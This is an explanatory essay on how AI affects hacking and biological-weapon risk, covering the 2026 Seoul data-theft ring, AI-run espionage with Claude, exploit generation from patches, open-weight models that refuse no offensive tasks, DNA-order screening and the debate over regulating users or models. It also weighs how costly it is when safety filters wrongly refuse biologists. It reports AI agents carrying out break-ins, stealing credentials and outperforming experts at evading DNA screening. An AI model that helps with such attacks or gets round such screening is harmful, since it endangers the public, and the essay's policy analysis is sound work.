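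In 2014 hackers stole data from about 500 million Yahoo accounts. American prosecutors charged four men in 2017, including two officers of Russia's security service. One of them, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada. Police arrested him there, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison. The other three were in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, and they never stood trial in the United States.

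The best-known estimate of how often American authorities act on such crimes comes from Third Way, a think tank in Washington. Its report *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) estimated about three enforcement actions for every 1,000 reported incidents, or perhaps one for every 2,000 if unreported incidents are included. The World Economic Forum used the lower rate in its *Global Risks Report 2020*. The estimate is old, and it is rough because it draws on complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), most of which concern fraud, and because one arrest can settle many complaints. Even if the true rate were ten times the higher figure, or about 3%, it would be far below the rate for shootings in the United States, where police make an arrest in about a third of cases.

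But a persistent hacker runs this small risk repeatedly. If each break-in carried a separate 0.3% chance of punishment, someone who broke into 90 organisations would have a 24% chance of being punished at least once, and someone who broke into 1,000 would have a 95% chance. AI lets one person attack many more targets, so it could make punishment more likely for a hacker who lives within reach of the police. The extra attacks make almost no difference for a hacker whose government protects him, because his chance of punishment is close to zero each time.

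### Ninety victims and one complaint in South Korea

On 26 October 2026 police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people suspected of breaking into about 90 South Korean organisations over 13 months and taking about 8.2 million records. They had never before caught suspects in a large hacking case involving generative AI, according to *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026), a report for the technology site ZDNet Korea. The victims included hospitals, universities, 21 golf courses and 12 private academies.

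The group allegedly threatened to publish what it had taken and demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Only one organisation paid, and it paid about $230.

The alleged ringleader, 32, taught himself to hack and has no computing degree. Police presented the case as a sign that AI is lowering the barrier to cybercrime. But he had worked for three years at a security company, where he carried out mock attacks to test defences, so the case is weak evidence that AI can turn a beginner into a hacker.

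It is much better evidence about the speed of break-ins. In late August 2026 he allegedly began to rely on AI, combining a free Chinese-made tool for testing networks with an AI coding agent. The group had broken into about 30 organisations in the previous year, and it then broke into 60 more in a little over 40 days, more than 15 times the earlier rate.

Only 15 of the victims reported the crime. A complaint from one of them in June started the investigation. Police arrested five accomplices between July and September, and in early October they caught a man in his twenties who allegedly gave the others instructions over Telegram. They then identified the ringleader from records of the hacking and arrested him on 15 October, about four months after the investigation began.

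One complaint was enough to expose the whole group, which supports the idea that a hacker who attacks more often is more likely to be caught. However, about two-thirds of the break-ins came after police had started arresting the accomplices. Either the ringleader did not expect anyone to trace him or he did not care. Before AI, the group would have hit about ten more victims during four months of detective work.

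Attackers used the same tool that month against several large South Korean banks. *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that police increased the team on those cases from 28 people to 43 after confirming data leaks at seven financial firms. That is about six investigators per firm, and the owner of a golf course can expect far fewer. *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Japanese companies, including SoftBank and Daiwa Securities, were attacked at about the same time, and that experts expect the number of attacks to stay high.

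Microsoft said on 21 October that a hacking group linked to China had also used the tool, against hundreds of institutions around the world. If the group's members are in China, they face a much lower risk of arrest by the police in Seoul than the man now in custody there did.

### Hackers whom nobody could arrest

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. China denied involvement. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, describes this as the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, while people chose the targets and approved the main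 steps.

The campaign was less impressive than that percentage suggests. The hackers got into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little detail for anyone to check its account.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. But people who hack on their government's orders have no reason to fear the police at home, and they could open new accounts or use another company's model.

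In September 2026, Google's investigators described how a thief, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. They also fixed technical problems without help.

People were still involved in each of these cases. Google said in September that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against a real target. Booz Allen Hamilton reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August, so the two firms may define autonomy differently. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said hackers were increasingly moving from simple requests to teams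 of AI agents.

Of the three sets of hackers, only the South Koreans are known to have faced arrest. They earned almost nothing, but they lived in the country whose companies they attacked. The state-backed group was probably the most capable and had the lowest risk of arrest. The credential thief's risk depends on where he lives, which Google may not know.

When a break-in is fast, police lose the chance to interrupt it. They may need days to get a warrant, and by then the thief may have sold the passwords. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Speed does not by itself weaken deterrence, though, because a court can punish a six-hour theft as harshly as a six-month one.

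### Repairing PHP before anyone attacked it

Even when police cannot interrupt a break-in, the owner of the computer can prevent it by repairing the flaw the hacker would use. In the deterrence condition, repair lowers g, the offender's expected gain, rather than raising p or f, so a smaller threat of punishment may be enough. Repair also stops people whom no threat would deter.

In October 2026, AI helped start a race of this kind over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October for the flaws, which security researchers had found using models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

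News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

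A fix protects a website only after its owner installs it. In 2017 hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from the American credit agency Equifax, which had not installed a two-month-old fix on one of its systems. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Working out how to exploit it used to take expertise that few people had, which gave owners some time to install the fix.

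AI is shortening the time it takes to turn a published security fix into a working attack. Anthropic found that its strongest model at the time could often do this, and that its public models sometimes could with their safeguards turned off. Open-weight models can do it too. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

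An attack that is built faster can reach many more servers. Suppose that owners update half of the remaining vulnerable servers every week. About 6% of the servers will still be exposed to an attack that takes four weeks to build, compared with about 91% for an attack that takes one day.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written that month, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) asks whether he had underestimated the danger. He describes a run of serious software flaws that people had begun to call "Black October" and cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are repairing software than before. That is a reasonable reading of October, but five days without mass attacks on PHP sites are weak evidence of whether defenders will fix the next serious flaw before attackers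 exploit it.

### Checking who uses the strongest models

AI companies can also try to keep attackers from using the models that are best at finding flaws. A security tester does much the same things to a network as an attacker, but with the owner's permission. A model asked to probe a network usually cannot distinguish an authorized test from an attack.

An AI provider can check some of this outside the conversation. Security firms have offices, staff and clients, so the provider can ask a customer to prove who he is and where he works before it lifts the restrictions on his account. OpenAI introduced such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Sellers of explosives precursors in the EU similarly ask professional buyers what business they are in. Vetting is better targeted here than it would be for AI-assisted fraud, since far fewer people need to test networks than need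 to write emails about payments.

Vetting still burdens some people who do useful work. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that websites depend on, and many of them, like many students and independent researchers, have no employer to vouch for them. It is unclear how often restrictions block legitimate security work, partly because a company that refuses a request seldom learns what the customer would have done with the answer. Companies could learn more by counting how many refused customers later pass a check, though that would miss those who give up.

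Vetting can also let the wrong people in. The alleged ringleader in South Korea had tested networks professionally for three years, so he might have passed a check based only on experience.

For this reason companies also monitor what customers do once they have access. Google found a suspected Chinese espionage group using its Gemini model to design a system for automated break-ins, and disabled the accounts and other resources involved before the group got the system working. Anthropic caught the group that used Claude only after the attacks had started. Monitoring combines the two approaches, since the company waits for suspicious behaviour but can then act before more harm is done.

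The remaining precaution is to give defenders a new model first. According to *a year to fix security*, a blog post by the programmer jyn, two American programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, have helped companies, governments and nonprofits use the strongest models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Although glad that the programmes exist, jyn is uneasy that both later became products for sale.

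Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and to Mozilla's improved methods of directing them and filtering out false alarms.

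Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders can now win "decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Software companies used to assume that they could never find all of these flaws, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Mozilla may be right about Firefox, which has a large security team and updates itself on most computers. But the number of flaws Mozilla fixed does not show how many are left, and many organisations run old software that nobody is repairing.

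### Six or seven months to prepare

Vetting, monitoring and account bans don't stop people from misusing an open-weight model they have downloaded. Google suspects another group linked to China of running such models on cloud computers it had broken into, where no AI company could see the group's requests.

Developers of open models can train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove that training, and some models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in testing by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks.

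The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, though, which gives defenders some time. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compared models on an index of cybersecurity skills for the research group Epoch AI. They found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on the index in October 2026, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

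Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had reached a similar result in July. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open models performed like closed ones released four or five months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

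These estimates depend on the test. In August, GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at reproducing known flaws but trailed them at building attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI's simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-defended bank. The lag between closed and open models may also be uneven. AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results could not show how soon open models would match them.

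If the lag stays at six to seven months, criminals can download an open model in October or November that does what only a closed model could do in April. Open models can also be cheaper. At the listed prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

Some writers conclude that restricting the closed models has little point. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that nobody can any longer reserve powerful hacking tools for people with good intentions. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which told organisations in June to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

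He is right that restrictions cannot keep these abilities from criminals for long, but a delay can still help. Mozilla made more than a year's worth of repairs in one month, and a flaw that it repairs during a delay stays repaired. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a delay an adaptation buffer. Z.ai accepted part of this reasoning when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is enough for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital needs longer because it has to test each update on its medical equipment.

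Taking open-weight models off the market would also hurt defenders. A bank that does not want to send its code to an AI company can run an open-weight model on its own computers to search the code for flaws, and no supplier can withdraw that model later. The case for restricting an open-weight model therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and the answer may change as defenders catch up on repairs.

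Much of what organisations can do in six months is routine, such as installing updates within days, replacing equipment that no longer receives them, and requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cybersecurity services, wants the US government to set binding deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure. A power company can hire people to meet a deadline, but most of the golf courses and private academies among the South Korean victims cannot, so they depend on suppliers to install updates for them.

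## Biological weapons and the help AI could give

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new disease that quickly. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, and poor countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. An attacker who released a contagious disease could therefore do most of the damage before police had a suspect. Biological attacks are very rare, so the evidence on how well law enforcement handles them comes from a few cases, none involving a contagious disease.

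### Eight years on the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak ended once people were no longer exposed to the contaminated mail.

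Investigators spent 600,000 hours on the case, or about 300 years of full-time work. They interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses, worked on six continents and used 29 laboratories. Biological attacks suit after-the-fact enforcement well in one respect, because they are so rare that police can put enormous effort into each. By comparison, a detective who handles online child abuse may receive 2,000 reports a year.

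The investigation first focused on the wrong man. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, a "person of interest". Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million and then cleared him. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the same institute. Ivins died after an overdose on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone, but no jury heard the evidence.

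The FBI had relied partly on genetic tests that linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's laboratory. At the FBI's request, the National Research Council reviewed the tests and found that they were consistent with this link but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock. Alice Gast, who chaired the panel, called the evidence "not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The panel did not review the ordinary police evidence, so its doubts do not clear Ivins. Genetic sequencing has improved greatly since, and investigators would probably narrow the search faster today. Even so, a would-be attacker could learn from this case that he might stay free for seven years while the police pursued someone else.

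### Nine months between two attacks in Japan

Japanese police had a chance to stop the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo before it attacked the Tokyo subway. In June 1994 cult members released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Suspicion fell on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called for help and whose wife was gravely injured. By November, police scientists had found traces of sarin's by-products near one of the cult's compounds. The police planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but two days before it, cult members released sarin on the subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

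The cult apparently attacked to disrupt the raid it was expecting. If so, the prospect of arrest did not prevent the second attack and may have brought it forward. In 2018, 23 years after that attack, Japan hanged 13 members of the cult, including its leader. The punishment was as severe as the law allowed, but it came too late to protect the passengers.

### Harm without a ceiling

Sarin and anthrax rarely harm anyone the gas or spores do not reach directly. A disease that spreads from person to person can keep killing after the attacker has used up everything he made, so the harm has no obvious limit. If an attack kills 10 million people and the attacker has an even chance of being punished, the standard formula calls for a penalty as bad as 20 million deaths, but a court can take at most the attacker's own life.

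The threat of punishment is also least likely to deter the people most likely to use such a weapon. A contagious disease may reach the attacker's own family and supporters, so it is of little use to someone who wants money, territory or a political concession. That leaves mainly people who want mass death for its own sake, some of whom expect to die themselves, as many mass shooters do.

It also would not always be clear that a crime had taken place, so an attacker who released a disease secretly might never be investigated. The anthrax letters were obviously an attack, but scientists and governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began.

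When the harm is this large, very small probabilities matter. Suppose that 10,000 people could make a pandemic virus, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year, and that one attempt in ten causes a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Such a pandemic would happen about once in 1,000 years, which averages 10,000 deaths a year. If a new technology gave 1 million people the same ability, and they were just as likely to try, the average would rise to 1 million deaths a year. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows why people who accept the open sale of most tools want to control such a technology in advance.

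### Registering dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post using a false letterhead. The supplier became suspicious when he complained about slow delivery. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because owning the bacteria was not a crime unless they could prove that he meant to use them as a weapon.

Congress began regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens the next year. After the anthrax letters, it also required every laboratory that keeps any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins to register. The FBI now checks the people who have access to them. British laboratories must tell the Home Office what they hold, and the police can order them to improve their security.

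Registration is well targeted, because hardly anyone outside a few hundred laboratories has a lawful use for these organisms. But it does little to stop a trusted insider. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was a government scientist whose job involved working with anthrax, so he would have appeared on any register. Registration also relies on pathogens being available only from laboratories or from nature. In 2002, scientists showed that this was no longer true by building poliovirus from manufactured DNA.

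### Screening DNA orders

Researchers routinely order custom-made DNA online. The material for the poliovirus experiment cost $300,000 in 2002 and would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP. Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the IFP report. They are not neutral, but they give good reasons to treat DNA suppliers as a point of control. Only about 200 suppliers worldwide make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the EU. Suppliers also learn from each order who the customer is and what he wants. They can see that a sequence comes from smallpox, whereas a shop that sells laboratory glassware learns nothing about a buyer's purpose.

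Screening means comparing each order for synthetic DNA with a list of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer is a genuine researcher. Many leading companies have done this voluntarily for more than a decade, but others do not because screening costs money and they see little risk to themselves. IFP notes that no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

Tests have confirmed gaps in screening. IFP staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody questioned them. One fragment is harmless by itself, but the episode shows how little checking some orders receive. A 2025 study suggested that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished tests support the general conclusion. Some companies that said they screened orders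 did so poorly.

Screening software also has to catch dangerous proteins that AI models have rewritten so that their DNA no longer resembles the listed version. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) cut such rewritten sequences into short pieces and tested them on four programs recently updated by their makers to detect rewritten sequences. Two of the four reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), and upgrades improved the other two. IFP considers companies that do not screen at all a more urgent problem, which is sensible, because an attacker can order from them without disguising the sequence.

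### How many suppliers have to screen

IFP argues that screening can work even if some companies are careless, as long as attackers do not know which companies screen. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. IFP proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen, and that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

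Screening works much better when customers don't know which companies do it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 80% of companies screen orders and each catches 90% of the dangerous ones. A company chosen at random would then let a dangerous order through 28% of the time. If each refusal had an even chance of leading the police to the customer, and he otherwise tried another company at random, he would eventually succeed about 44% of the time and be caught about 56% of the time. If he knew which companies did not screen, he would succeed every time.

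Those odds might well deter a car thief, but a person who expects to die may accept them, and a single success could start a pandemic. Still, an arrest at this stage has a considerable advantage over the anthrax investigation because it comes before anyone has fallen ill, so it also stops people whom no threat would deter.

### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy DNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A scientist who breaks it can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years,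 according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised. This requirement resembles the software New York wants in 3D printers, but is far better targeted, because there are fewer machines and a dangerous sequence is easier to recognise than a gun part.

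Private laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the rules, as the title of NTI's commentary implies, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. The policy can still affect such a person indirectly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that there are ways to alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

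The government will also publish a list of approved suppliers, which scientists need in order to comply, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. IFP had warned against publishing such lists because they help attackers work out which suppliers to avoid. A law requiring every supplier to screen orders would largely remove this problem, and bills to do so are before both houses of Congress. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a control that falls on another industry, but the letter was also signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which already pay for screening and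 lose business to rivals that do not.

Europe has no binding screening law yet. The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act with screening and reporting duties that would extend to benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The act was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The EESC (2026), a committee that advises the EU's institutions, wants the EU to license recipients of the most worrying products, much as it controls drug precursors. Britain's guidance is voluntary, but ministers were considering a law in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

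American rules may spread screening abroad before other governments legislate. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign companies to screen so they can keep selling to American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that bought better software for this reason.

Screening would burden honest customers little. Free programs can compare sequences, and one study cited by IFP found that AI reduced the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, while a typical gene costs $70 to $210. A British analysis estimated that compulsory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. That estimate must rely on a guess about how likely a deliberate pandemic is, but screening costs so little that even a small probability would justify it.

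### Novices in a real laboratory

Whether AI makes such an attack more likely depends on how much it helps people who could not otherwise carry one out. The largest laboratory trial so far gives little sign that AI provided such help in mid-2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to teach themselves skills such as growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half could search the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters on dangerous biology switched off.

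Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. About 69% grew cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance by the usual test. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62.

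So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks alone.

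### Novices at a computer

AI helps much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets also had results from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with language models scored higher than the experts on three. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

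*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In it, 527 teams played attackers, and 67 specialists judged the results without knowing who had used AI. Overall, the help AI gave was below the researchers' threshold of concern, and they were least worried about biological weapons. The earlier studies it lists include a 2024 trial with 15 teams, which found no significant benefit, and the study by Zhang and colleagues, which had only 57 participants.

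The results conflict less than they seem to, because some trials measured performance on computer tasks and others measured laboratory work. A model can supply facts and correct a plan, which is most of what a computer task requires. In the laboratory, it cannot give a beginner manual skill, and it cannot help him with dying cells unless he notices something wrong and asks.

### What developers did about the risk

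AI companies began adding safeguards before there was clear evidence of harm. In an Anthropic trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to obtain a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as people who planned without it. In May 2025 the company said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training. It released Opus 4 with separate programs that detect requests about such weapons and block the answers, and with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

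Reflection, a newer developer, compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. In the test, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices using one of the two models had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help, but it admits that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an outlier, and that the findings may not apply to other pathogens.

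Reflection compared Beam with a rival to learn how much risk the release would add. That is a reasonable question for one company to ask, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, the help available to attackers could grow a little each time without any single release looking dangerous.

The filters inconvenience biologists who have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens. Suppose they wrongly refuse 100,000 questions a month and each refusal wastes $5 of someone's time. That $6 million a year would be worthwhile if the filters reduced the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in a million. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster were large enough. The argument is more persuasive for a filter that wastes little time than for one that keeps vaccine researchers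 from their work.

### Whether skill is still the obstacle

Sceptics think attackers never failed for lack of information. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, and tried for years to make biological weapons. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building but harmed nobody, because they had used a harmless vaccine strain. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the sceptics, since most of the novices failed even when given a laboratory and materials. Britain's AI Security Institute found that more recent models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

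Complete novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they ask better questions and can recognise a bad answer. Such people far outnumber expert virologists. The models have also improved since the summer of 2025. The IFP report, whose writers work for an organisation that helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, predicts that the trial is more likely than not to be the last of its kind to find no effect.

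Both sides have a point, but about different periods. The trials are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. They are much weaker evidence about what a biology graduate could do with a model from late 2026. A government that waited for a trial to show a large effect would also start its controls after the models that produced the effect had been released.

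### At the model or at the DNA supplier

Controls at DNA suppliers work whether an attacker uses any AI model or none at all. An attacker who uses an open-weight model to avoid a company's filters still needs physical material, which a supplier can withhold.

However, supplier screening misses an insider who already has a pathogen, and AI could make screening easier to evade. The review reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on tests that included evading DNA screening. A developer that blocks requests for help with evasion therefore also helps protect supplier screening. The developer's filters can also catch someone earlier, while they are still planning, though a question to a chatbot is weaker evidence of intent than an order for part of a dangerous virus.

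AI companies and DNA suppliers can make each other's checks more effective. Google DeepMind has built a prototype watermark for AI-designed proteins, described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA supplier could use it to identify where a design came from, though not if the model's maker had left the watermark out. Sentinel Bio is supporting a credential that would let biologists prove once that their work is legitimate, then use the credential with both AI companies and DNA suppliers. This would spare honest researchers many mistaken refusals.

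A government can use both of these controls, and neither is reliable enough to make the other unnecessary. If it could have only one, screening at every DNA supplier would be the better choice, since it costs little and open-weight models do not defeat it. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would save lives whether an outbreak began with an attacker, an accident or an animal.

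## The dispute over punishing AI users or restricting AI models

Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker without restricting the AI model that helped him, but many proposed laws would put duties on the companies that build models. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Almost everyone agrees that using AI does not excuse a crime. The dispute is over whether the law should also restrict the models, and for how long a restriction could work.

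### Leaving the toolmaker alone

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, is a leading advocate of regulating only how people use AI. It invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on developers, which is a reason to check its arguments but not to dismiss them. Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the firm, points out that no single law governs how companies build computers. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the manufacturer. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, adds that lawmakers didn't regulate the development of the basic protocols that carry email and web pages, and held people responsible for how they used them.

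This argument is stronger for a general-purpose model, which has far more uses than a hammer. A rule on development affects every user of the model, while a prosecution affects only the person accused of harm. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls regulating development a "bank shot", meaning an indirect approach. The firm argues that a government that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters instead of making every developer write an assessment of how its product could be used for fraud. Large companies can afford lawyers to write these assessments but many start-ups can't, so the rules could leave customers with fewer companies to choose from. In the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm's staff also argue that rules on development are easy to evade and soon out of date.

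The firm accepts that its approach works only if someone enforces the law. It wants more money and technical expertise for prosecutors, and warns that without them liability rules are "paper tigers". Enforcement is the weakest part of its case, because more money would help police with frauds they now ignore but would not get hackers extradited from countries that protect them.

The hammer comparison also leaves out products that governments regulate before anyone is harmed. Governments require seat belts in cars and make companies test new drugs before selling them, and they also let injured people sue the manufacturers. Those rules mainly concern accidents, but the American rule on gun kits and the European rules on explosives precursors restrict sellers to prevent deliberate harm.

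Even a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes some measures aimed at models rather than users. It asks Congress to have a federal office test whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and proposes that developers of powerful models publish basic facts about them. Testing a model doesn't restrict it, but officials who found a dangerous one would have to decide what to do next, and the roadmap's only guidance is that they should act on evidence.

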